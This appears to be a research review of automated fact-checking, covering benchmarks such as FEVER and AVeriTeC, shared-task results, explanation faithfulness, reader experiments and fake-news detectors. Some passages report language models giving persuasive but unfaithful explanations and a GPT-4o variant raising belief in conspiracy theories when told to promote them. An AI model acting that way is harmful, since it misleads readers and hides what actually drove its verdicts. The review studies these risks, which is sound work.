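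Results vary a lot between tasks. *SciTrue* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest single models at verifying scientific claims, and that adding them to a group of other models raised the group's score from 93.5 to 96.2 out of 100. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), seven commercial models judged 800 claims with little or no reasoning enabled. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on true and false claims, ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two weakest models labelled 68% to 70% of the true claims false, so they would be unusable as automatic filters.

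Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* compares five frontier systems on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform. The systems disagreed on 63% of the claims, so users who put the same claim to different systems will often get different verdicts. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody had established the correct verdicts. It also counts even neighbouring answers on the five-point scale from "true" to "false" as disagreement.

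### Claims that are partly true

"Not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" are the hardest labels to predict, partly because they are rare. They make up only 7.0% and 7.6% of AVeriTeC's development set, so a system that never used either could still reach 85% accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the dataset's 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on either label. The two labels are also harder to justify than "supported" or "refuted", for which one good passage can be enough. To choose either one, a system has to consider all the evidence and conclude that none of it settles the matter.

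The boundaries between the labels are partly a matter of convention. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a claim counts as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. Under the prompt that Pavlíček and colleagues used, the same claim would be labelled "not enough evidence", so a model can fail one test and pass the other with identical reasoning.

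The two labels call for different responses. Another search may find missing evidence, but it won't help if the system already has evidence on both sides and reports only one. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied this second failure with gold evidence from AVeriTeC. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but contained a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three language models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, leaving out the qualification.

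Xu then tested four newer models on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The models labelled 21% to 48% of these claims "supported" or "refuted", with GPT-5.6 Terra at 29%. These rates came from a prompt that explained the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples of it and told the models not to collapse such cases into one side. With a prompt that only named the four labels, the rates were 59% to 64%. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence had two sides, two of the models identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong, so they could often detect the disagreement but did not reflect it in their verdicts. These results depend on AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels, whose reliability nobody has independently checked.

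These models still did far better on conflicting evidence than the judges in the Tribunal study, which recognised at most 7 of 45 cases. The instructions may explain most of the difference. AVeriTeC's label covers cherry-picking as well as contradictory sources, and Xu explained this in the prompt. Pavlíček and colleagues reserved the label for passages that confirm and contradict the same assertion, and told the judges that one false part refutes a whole claim.

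That last rule matters for disinformation that mixes truth and falsehood. If Holt closed half of the libraries but crime did not double, "refuted" is a defensible verdict on a sentence that alleges both, but it wrongly suggests that the closures were also invented. Splitting the sentence into separate claims before judging it avoids this. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a system that breaks a claim into parts, gives each part to more than one independent reader and records the answers that led to the final verdict.

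Splitting a claim into parts doesn't help when every part is true and the claim misleads by omission. The boast "I have never lost a game of chess" has only one part, and a search of tournament records would find nothing to contradict it. To give a useful verdict, the system would have to check whether the speaker has ever played.

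## Tests of the whole pipeline

A test of the whole pipeline gives a system only a claim, and perhaps its date and speaker. The system has to find the evidence and reach a verdict, whereas a model that is given the evidence skips much of a fact-checker's work. The best-known benchmarks for this are FEVER, which uses invented claims, and AVeriTeC, which uses real ones.

### Where the claims come from

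James Thorne and colleagues released FEVER in 2018. Annotators wrote its claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. For example, an annotator who read that the Danube flows through ten countries could write the false claim that it flows through six. A system has to find the relevant Wikipedia sentences and choose one of the usual three labels. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), FEVER introduced these labels. Altering sentences yields many claims at low cost, but it makes the task easier than real fact-checking because every refuted claim has a page that contradicts it.

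*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) instead started from 8,000 articles by fact-checking organisations. One annotator extracted the main claim and added missing context, such as which country "we have 21 million unemployed" refers to. A second turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages published before the claim. The fact-check itself could not serve as evidence. A third annotator saw only the claim, questions and answers, and chose a verdict. If the second and third annotators disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps. If the new annotators also disagreed, the team discarded the claim. This left 4,568 claims.

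One claim is that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 3.4% in 2018. They labelled the claim "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

The verdicts are open to dispute. When other annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 on a variant better suited to uneven labels. The labels are uneven because journalists mostly choose dubious claims to check. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right on 62% of the claims in the original test set.

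### How the AVeriTeC score works

The AVeriTeC score gives no credit for such guesses. A correct verdict counts only if the system also found good enough evidence. FEVER has a similar rule and can look for exact matches, because all its evidence comes from Wikipedia. On the open web the same fact may appear on many pages, so the original AVeriTeC score compares wording. If Y is the set of question-answer pairs that the annotators wrote, the evidence score is

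u = (1 / |Y|) · max Σ f(ŷ, y)

Here f is METEOR, the word-overlap measure also used for claim normalization, y is one of the annotators' pairs, and ŷ is the system's pair matched to it. The maximum is over all one-to-one matchings of the two sets, and only the system's first ten pairs count. The final score is the share of claims with u ≥ 0.25 and a correct verdict.

Suppose the annotators wrote three pairs and the best matches overlap by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.06. Then u is 0.27, and a correct verdict counts. Without the second match, u would be 0.17 and the same verdict would not count.

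Good evidence can fail this rule because it uses different words. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator looked up the country's rank in Africa (ninth of 53) and another looked up the average consumption per person (7.1 litres). Both are reasonable, but the answers hardly overlap. On the 100 claims that two sets of annotators worked on, one set's evidence scored an average of only 0.22 against the other's, below the cutoff that systems have to reach.

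### The shared tasks of 2024, 2025 and 2026

Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe the first competition built on AVeriTeC. Teams could use any model, and the organisers supplied an average of 955 web pages per claim so that nobody had to pay for searches. InFact, which used GPT-4o, won with a score of 63%. HerO, which used the open Llama models, came second with 57%. The order might have been different without the evidence condition, since HerO's verdicts on the 500 development claims were right 75.2% of the time and InFact's 72.4%, according to Putta and colleagues.

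The evidence condition did not work well that year. Participants rated samples of the evidence by hand, and METEOR scores had almost no correlation (0.005) with their ratings of how much of the reference evidence the samples covered. In one case, the system's evidence scored highly because its wording was similar to the annotators', although its figures contradicted theirs. The organisers also found that the supplied pages included fact-checks of some test claims. They later removed these, but some of the verdicts behind the 63% may have come straight from a fact-checker.

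The 2025 task, which Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, had much tighter limits. Systems had to use open models, run on a single graphics processor with 23 GB of memory without calling outside services, and average no more than a minute per claim. The organisers, who ran every entry themselves, wanted results that others could reproduce and systems that fact-checking organisations could afford.

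They also replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and measures the share of them that the system's evidence supports. A verdict counted only if this share was more than half. The metric's correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to 0.40. AIC CTU won with 33%, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and taking 54 seconds per claim. Another system, EFC, took seven seconds per claim and scored 20%.

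*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor task for claims that combine text and images. The task allowed commercial models again. Evidence had to cover at least 30% of the reference evidence, and any images in it had to resemble the annotators' images.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | About 2,200, text | 1,000, text | 352, text and images |
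| Models | Any | Open models only | Any |
| Hardware and time | No set limit | One 23 GB processor, one minute per claim | No set limit |
| Evidence measure and cutoff | METEOR, 0.25 | Ev2R recall, 0.5 | Ev2R recall with image check, 0.3 |
| Correlation with human ratings of coverage | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Best score | 63% | 33% | 55% |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20% | 11% |

The claims, limits and evidence measure all changed, so the drop from 63% to 33% doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse. Usmanova and colleagues later tested AIC CTU's system on older AVeriTeC claims with the 2024 measure, and it scored 54%. The ban on commercial models may have lowered scores less than it seems. When the 2025 organisers put GPT-4o into AIC CTU's system, its score fell to 27%, although they had not adapted the prompts to GPT-4o.

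### Nine models on four datasets

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues published a comparison of nine models on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. SciFact pairs expert-written claims about biomedical findings with research abstracts. ClimateCheck's social-media posts are checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts, and Climate-FEVER's claims are checked against Wikipedia.

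Four of the nine were trained classifiers that read only the claim. Two applied logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to word counts weighted by TF-IDF or BM25. The other two, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, were fine-tuned language models. The researchers also tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, with and without retrieved evidence, and two entries from the 2025 task, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY. They call SANCTUARY the runner-up, although it finished third. The ninth was random guessing. The table gives macro-F1.

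| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | No | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| TF-IDF classifier | No | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| BM25 classifier | No | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Longformer | No | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B | No | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
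| Llama 8B | Yes | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B | No | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

SANCTUARY was the best system on SciFact, with a score of 0.70, but it scored 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing. One reason is that posts and abstracts use different language. A post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis" may share no words with the research that confirms it.

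The ClimateCheck figures are uncertain because they don't match the study's breakdown by label. SANCTUARY's F1 scores for the three labels are 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37, which average 0.51, not the reported 0.31. On the other datasets, the overall and per-label figures agree closely. A score of 0.51 would put SANCTUARY well above chance, but still behind all four trained classifiers that used no evidence.

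On AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence affected Llama 8B more than Llama 70B. It raised the smaller model's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 31.0% to 52.6% but lowered it on ClimateCheck from 52.6% to 28.2%. The breakdown by label for ClimateCheck also shows a loss for Llama 8B, but it shows a small gain for Llama 70B instead of the reported loss, so the harm to the larger model is less certain.

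Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck because the Llama models gained 14 to 22 points with gold evidence. Poor retrieval doesn't fully explain the ClimateCheck results. Gold evidence added 14 points for Llama 8B there, which would bring it to about 42%, still below the 52.6% it reached with no evidence. The 42% is approximate because the two tests used different retrieval methods, but the gap suggests that the model also had trouble relating a formal abstract to an informal post.

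### What a claim-only baseline reveals

A claim-only baseline predicts the verdict from the claim's words, without seeing any evidence. If most training posts that contain "hoax" are refuted, a word-counting classifier learns to label other posts with that word as refuted, even one that correctly calls a forged photograph a hoax. When such a classifier does well, the dataset's labels are partly predictable from wording. The cause may be the way researchers collected the claims, or a real pattern in what people get wrong. Either way, a system can score well on the dataset without using its evidence.

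The TF-IDF classifier beat random guessing by 0.27 macro-F1 on ClimateCheck, 0.15 on Climate-FEVER, 0.14 on AVeriTeC and 0.06 on SciFact. SciFact is therefore the best of the four datasets for showing that a system uses evidence, and SANCTUARY's lead there is the most convincing result in the table. On AVeriTeC, the winner of the 2025 shared task only matched the TF-IDF classifier's macro-F1 of 0.37. It was more accurate, at 60.6% against 55.2%, but always answering "refuted" would have been about as accurate.

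Llama 70B's accuracy when given only the AVeriTeC claims is harder to interpret, because it may reflect real knowledge, clues in the wording or memorisation of the published verdicts.

Some apparent errors are faults in the labels. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models examine 40 wrong verdicts and decide whether the system, the label or an unclear guideline was to blame. Both models attributed 38% of the cases to wrong or debatable labels. The researchers therefore treat differences below about five points as possible noise. This rule of thumb is sensible, but they did not calculate it from the 38%, which covers only a small sample of errors, not the full datasets. The two models agreed on only 72% of the cases, and both come from the same company.

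### A frontier model and a searching agent

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the researchers repeated part of the test with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. They kept the prompt the same and varied only the evidence. They also tested an agent modelled on FIRE, which could run a second search if its confidence was low after the first.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
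|---|---:|---:|
| None | 51 | 38 |
| One search | 24 | 33 |
| Second search when unsure | 30 | 31 |
| Gold evidence | 55 | 39 |

On AVeriTeC, a single search cut the number of correct verdicts by more than half. The agent recovered six of the lost verdicts, but on ClimateCheck it did slightly worse than a single search. Usmanova and colleagues take this as proof that retrieval limits even a frontier model. This is weaker evidence about current search agents, because the agent tested used simple TF-IDF retrieval from a fixed collection and could search only twice.

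The first and last rows are harder to interpret. Compared with no evidence, gold evidence led to four more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck. A model that gets 51 of 63 claims right without evidence either learned a great deal about the subjects in training or was trained on the answers.

### Claims that the model has already seen

AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, and the dataset is public. A model's training data may therefore include both the claim and its verdict, a problem known as contamination. Blocking fact-checking sites during a search doesn't help if the model has already learned the verdict in training. The evidence condition helps only partly, since a model can reproduce a verdict from training while the search separately finds acceptable passages.

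AVeriTeC uses its newest claims as the test set, so that a model whose training data ended earlier could not have seen them. This protection no longer works once models are trained on later data. The original test claims end in December 2021. The 2025 task used claims from 2024, but Akhtar and colleagues estimate that the training data of Qwen3, the model entrants used most, runs to March 2025.

To check whether a model relies on memorised answers, researchers can test it on claims published after its training data ends. Cao and colleagues did this for the 2026 task by splitting the claims at January 2025, the training cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the winning team, HUMANE, used. HUMANE's system succeeded on 176 of the 330 older claims (53%) and 16 of the 22 newer ones (73%). If it had relied mainly on memory, its score should have fallen. The organisers suggest that evidence about recent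 events is easier to find, which could mask some of the effect of losing memorised answers. The true rates for old and new claims could also be the same, because with only 22 newer claims, the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 52% to 87%.

Braun and colleagues' test of DEFAME on 300 newer claims provides firmer evidence, since searching roughly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o alone reached 35% on these claims, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 81% on AVeriTeC claims without evidence, but the models and claims differ too much to attribute the whole gap to memory. The newer claims are the better guide to how well a system would check falsehoods that someone has just invented with a language model, because no existing model can have read a fact-check of those falsehoods.

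### Which survey conclusions hold up

The older surveys' account of progress in retrieval and verification is based largely on FEVER and similar datasets. That account holds for claims that can be settled from a known collection of documents, but it doesn't transfer directly to real claims. On real claims, the best systems in the three shared tasks gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence between 33% and 63% of the time. These results are compatible with Zeng and colleagues' more modest conclusion that software can take over the mechanical steps of checking.

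Vykopal and colleagues concluded in 2024 that outside evidence can make up for a model's errors and outdated knowledge. DEFAME's results on newer claims support this, but the ClimateCheck results show that the search has to find something useful. Dmonte and colleagues argued for repeated retrieval the same year, but the evidence for it is weaker. Repeated retrieval helped DEFAME, but it gave Pavlíček and colleagues no consistent gain and had mixed results with Claude Opus 4.8.

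The warnings in the 2022 survey by Guo and colleagues have held up best. The survey listed biased datasets among the unsolved problems, and four years later classifiers that read no evidence beat every evidence-based system on ClimateCheck. It also listed conflicting sources. Every 2025 entrant did badly on claims labelled as having conflicting evidence or too little evidence, and both labels were still hard in 2026, when HUMANE succeeded on about two of the seven conflicting claims and none of the roughly 21 that lacked evidence. The scoring may partly explain the score of zero, because a system has to match the annotators' evidence even when they found too little to judge the claim.

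## Explaining the verdict and its effect on readers

A bare verdict gives readers nothing to check, so most systems add a justification. For the invented claim that Mayor Holt has closed half of Norbridge's libraries, a system could highlight a council report's sentence about six of the twelve libraries. It could summarise all the retrieved passages in a paragraph, or list questions and answers in the style of AVeriTeC's annotators, such as "How many libraries did Norbridge have in 2022?" "Twelve." A language model could also write free text that argues from the evidence to the verdict. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describes three other types: rules that capture part of the decision, similar claims that people have already labelled, and small changes to the input that would alter the verdict.

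Highlights are the easiest to check, but readers have to work out how they lead to the verdict. Questions and answers show each step, but not the questions that the system left out. A summary can omit the only conflicting passage. Free-text explanations are the easiest to follow, but the model can invent the link between the evidence and the verdict.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the verdict. It can be convincing, and even accurate about the evidence, without being faithful. For example, a model might label a claim as refuted because the claim contains the word "hoax", the kind of shortcut that claim-only baselines reveal, and then generate a sound paragraph about the evidence. That paragraph gives readers good reasons for the verdict but doesn't show what determined it, so they can't foresee the model's mistakes on other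 claims.

Researchers can test highlights by deleting them. If H is the highlighted part of the evidence E, c the claim and ŷ the verdict, two differences matter:

drop without the highlights = P(ŷ | c, E) − P(ŷ | c, E without H)

drop with only the highlights = P(ŷ | c, E) − P(ŷ | c, H)

If a highlight is faithful, the model's confidence should drop a lot when the highlighted sentence is removed and only a little when that sentence is the only evidence left. For example, if a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.80 on all the evidence, 0.25 without the highlighted sentence and 0.75 on that sentence alone, the drops are 0.55 and 0.05. A small drop on removal is stronger evidence that the highlight is unfaithful when it persists after repeated deletion. The fine-tuned Llama model kept 89% of its accuracy after four rounds of deletion, so it can hardly have based most of its verdicts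 on the sentences it cited.

Free-text explanations are harder to test because they may not point to a particular passage that researchers can delete. Researchers can instead change a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the speaker's party. If the verdict changes but the explanations before and after discuss only unemployment figures, they have omitted the detail that changed it. The test covers only the details researchers think to change, so a model that passes may still omit other influences on its verdict.

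Another approach is to make the verdict depend on the stated reasons. In the Tribunal that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, code derives the label from the audited quotations, and a language model then writes the explanation without choosing the label. This shows which quotations produced the verdict, but not why the auditor accepted them or whether it should have.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

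For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. All ten stressed that readers must be able to repeat a published fact-check, using its links to sources, data and tools. They wanted software to explain its verdicts in a similarly repeatable way, by pointing to the exact part of the evidence behind a verdict, such as a sentence or a moment in a video, and by describing the search in terms a journalist would use. That description would cover the sources searched, the search terms and the reasons for keeping some results. Seven also wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data, partly because tools had worked poorly with African accents or languages other than English.

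Confidence scores were less useful to them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted the reason for the doubt, for instance that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. Current systems rarely give such reasons.

The fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation must be faithful to the tool's inner workings. Three would accept a clear explanation that wasn't, while others feared that a tool might give a made-up account of its method. Their own articles aren't complete records either, since they turn messy research into an orderly argument, but readers can follow the links and test that argument however the writer reached it. Evidence that readers can check may therefore matter more than faithfulness for publication, while faithfulness matters more to an editor deciding whether to trust the tool with the next claim.

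Ten volunteers can't show how common these views are, and what people ask for in an interview may not improve their decisions. Experiments with readers test this more directly.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions. GPT-3.5 generated the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

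| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Readers' accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, readers judged claims with 74% accuracy when given explanations and 73% when given passages, compared with 59% when given the claim alone. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Adding the passages raised accuracy in these cases from 35% to 43%, but with only 16 people in each group, the rise could be chance.

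Showing readers arguments for both sides protected them from wrong explanations but made correct ones less useful. GPT-3.5 could argue either side convincingly. When given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, it cited Wikipedia in both arguments, saying he ranked third in one and fifth, the correct rank, in the other.

If the rates in the table held for other models, explanations would beat passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models often exceed that, which favours explanations for everyday questions. Deliberate falsehoods are harder if attackers choose ones that models get wrong, and the last column of the table applies to those claims.

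Newer experiments support part of this result. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation made people more cautious. Similarly, readers in the 2023 experiment rejected wrong explanations most often because the explanations contradicted themselves. Models that write more coherently would give readers fewer such clues, but their explanations could still be wrong.

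*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less harm when the evidence was one click away. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B and chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third group saw only the verdict and a confidence score.

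Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Most participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies followed only 10% to 28% of links to outside sources. Explanations still reduced reading. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one.

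The participants were paid, had up to five minutes per claim, and were told that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Social-media users lack these advantages. The study also hid the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility, though a language model can easily supply them.

### Fact-checks of headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested short fact-checks on 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true, and reported either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose to open ChatGPT's, and some saw ones written by people. The main measure was discernment:

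discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 24), a medium effect of 0.50 standard deviations. They raised sharing discernment by 9 points, or 0.35 standard deviations. ChatGPT's fact-checks produced no significant gain, and people who had to see them scored 4.5 points lower on belief discernment than the control group (interval from a loss of 10 to a gain of 1).

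The model's mistakes explain much of this. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labelled four true headlines false and gave "unsure" verdicts on the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis, puts its accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely identified as true. Its errors also directly misled readers, whose belief fell by 13 points for true headlines it labelled false and rose by 9 points for false headlines it labelled "unsure".

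A more accurate model should therefore do better, and one did in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). In two experiments, 705 Americans each discussed eight headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web, and rated their trust on a five-point scale before and after. The chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true.

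| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The harm from a wrong verdict on a true headline was about as large as the benefit from a correct verdict. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's "unsure" answers in the earlier study did not. The chatbots drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, but it made little difference whether the outlets matched the participant's politics.

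The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change in trust may come from rating a headline twice. But rating twice can't easily explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the opposite one. The chatbots' accuracy is a weaker guide to how well they would detect new falsehoods, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible.

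*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots available on X, improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. An AI label in itself seems to matter less. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers believed AI had helped produce them.

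### Why dialogues can reduce false beliefs

Conversation had produced encouraging results even before these experiments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. *Science* later issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, although the researchers told Retraction Watch that a reanalysis upheld the findings (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). They published corrected data in September 2026, with 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* provides separate support, reporting a substantial reduction in an experiment with 1,224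 people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These results are compatible with the failure of ChatGPT's headline checks, because the task was easier. The researchers told the model which side to argue, so it didn't have to work out whether the claim was true. It could also answer each person's own reasons over three rounds, whereas headline readers got one short text. The main measure was also different: belief in a single conspiracy theory. A chatbot that cast doubt on everything could do well on that measure but would do badly on discernment, which also counts lost belief in true headlines.

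The same method can spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

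Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect to 4.6 points and left the debunking effect at 11.0. The remaining harm may partly reflect true statements arranged to mislead, although about 6% of the model's checkable claims were still clearly false. Corrections also worked in the first experiment, where a second conversation left belief 5.8 points below where it had started, but they help only the people who receive them.

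Being corrected also does not necessarily teach people to spot the next falsehood. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged real and AI-generated news items. A chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so fatigue or harder items could explain some of the decline. The researchers also removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot misjudged in advance testing, so the 21% measures help from a chatbot that had judged all the remaining items correctly.

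### Warning labels and the items without them

In the headline experiment, human fact-checks produced gains of 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing, which provides one benchmark for an automated system. Platforms more often use short warning labels. He and colleagues summarise earlier research in which labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in misinformation and people's willingness to share it, across political parties and even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. The effects were sometimes modest and may fade. An automated label has to match these effects without adding many errors, because wrong labels reduce trust in accurate news (the "tainted truth effect").

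Labelling some false posts may also lead readers to assume that the unlabelled ones have passed a check. This is called the implied truth effect. He and colleagues cite a single study for it, published by Pennycook and others in 2020, so there is much less evidence for this effect than there is that labels work. Neither of the headline experiments described above can serve as a replication, because neither compared labelled and unlabelled items in the same feed.

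Even a small effect could matter when labels are rare. Let c be the share of false posts with a label, d the fall in belief that a label causes, and u the rise in belief in each unlabelled false post. The average change in belief across all false posts is

change = (1 − c) · u − c · d

If a label lowers belief in a false post by 10 points (d) and the lack of one raises it by 1 point (u), both invented values, then labelling 40% of false posts lowers average belief in false posts by 3.4 points. If language models then produced ten times as many false posts and fact-checkers labelled no more than before, only 4% would be labelled and average belief would rise by about 0.6 points. In practice, u might shrink as labels became rarer, since readers would have less reason to think that anyone had checked the unlabelled posts. Marking those posts "not yet checked" might also stop readers from assuming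 that they had passed a check.

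## Detecting fake news from wording, source and spread

A fake-news detector classifies a story by how closely its wording, publisher or pattern of spread resembles those of earlier fakes. It doesn't have to look anything up, so it is fast and can classify stories that nobody has checked.

Surveys group detection methods by the information they use. In *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks*, Sattarov and Choi (2025) distinguish content-based, propagation-based, source-based and hybrid methods.

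| Family | Input | Typical model | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Words of the headline and text | Logistic regression, BERT | Probability that the item is fake | FakeBERT |
| Source | Publisher, author or account | Reliability list, decision trees | Rating or probability | Publisher feature of Cao and colleagues |
| Propagation | Posts, replies and reposts, and the links between them | Graph neural network | Probability that the story is fake | Bi-GCN |
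| Text and image | A post and its picture | Paired text and image encoders | Probability, sometimes with a mismatch score | SAFE |

### Wording

The simplest style-based detectors count words. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, uses a standard version called TF-IDF, which gives each word in an article the value

value = (1 + ln n) · (ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the article, N is the number of training articles, and df is the number of those that contain the word. As in BM25, rare words count for more. The program then divides every value by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long articles don't get higher values than short ones. Logistic regression multiplies each scaled value x by a learned weight w, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

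P(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Take an invented detector trained on 999 articles, and an article that contains only three words the detector knows:

| Word | Times in article | Training articles containing it | Scaled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| shocking | 3 | 49 | 0.94 | +2.5 | +2.35 |
| said | 1 | 599 | 0.17 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 199 | 0.29 | −2.0 | −0.59 |

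With b = −0.4, the total is 1.11, which gives a probability of 75%. The detector would flag the article at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more missed fakes. If the writer replaces "shocking" with a word the detector has never seen, the probability drops to 5%, even though the article makes the same claims.

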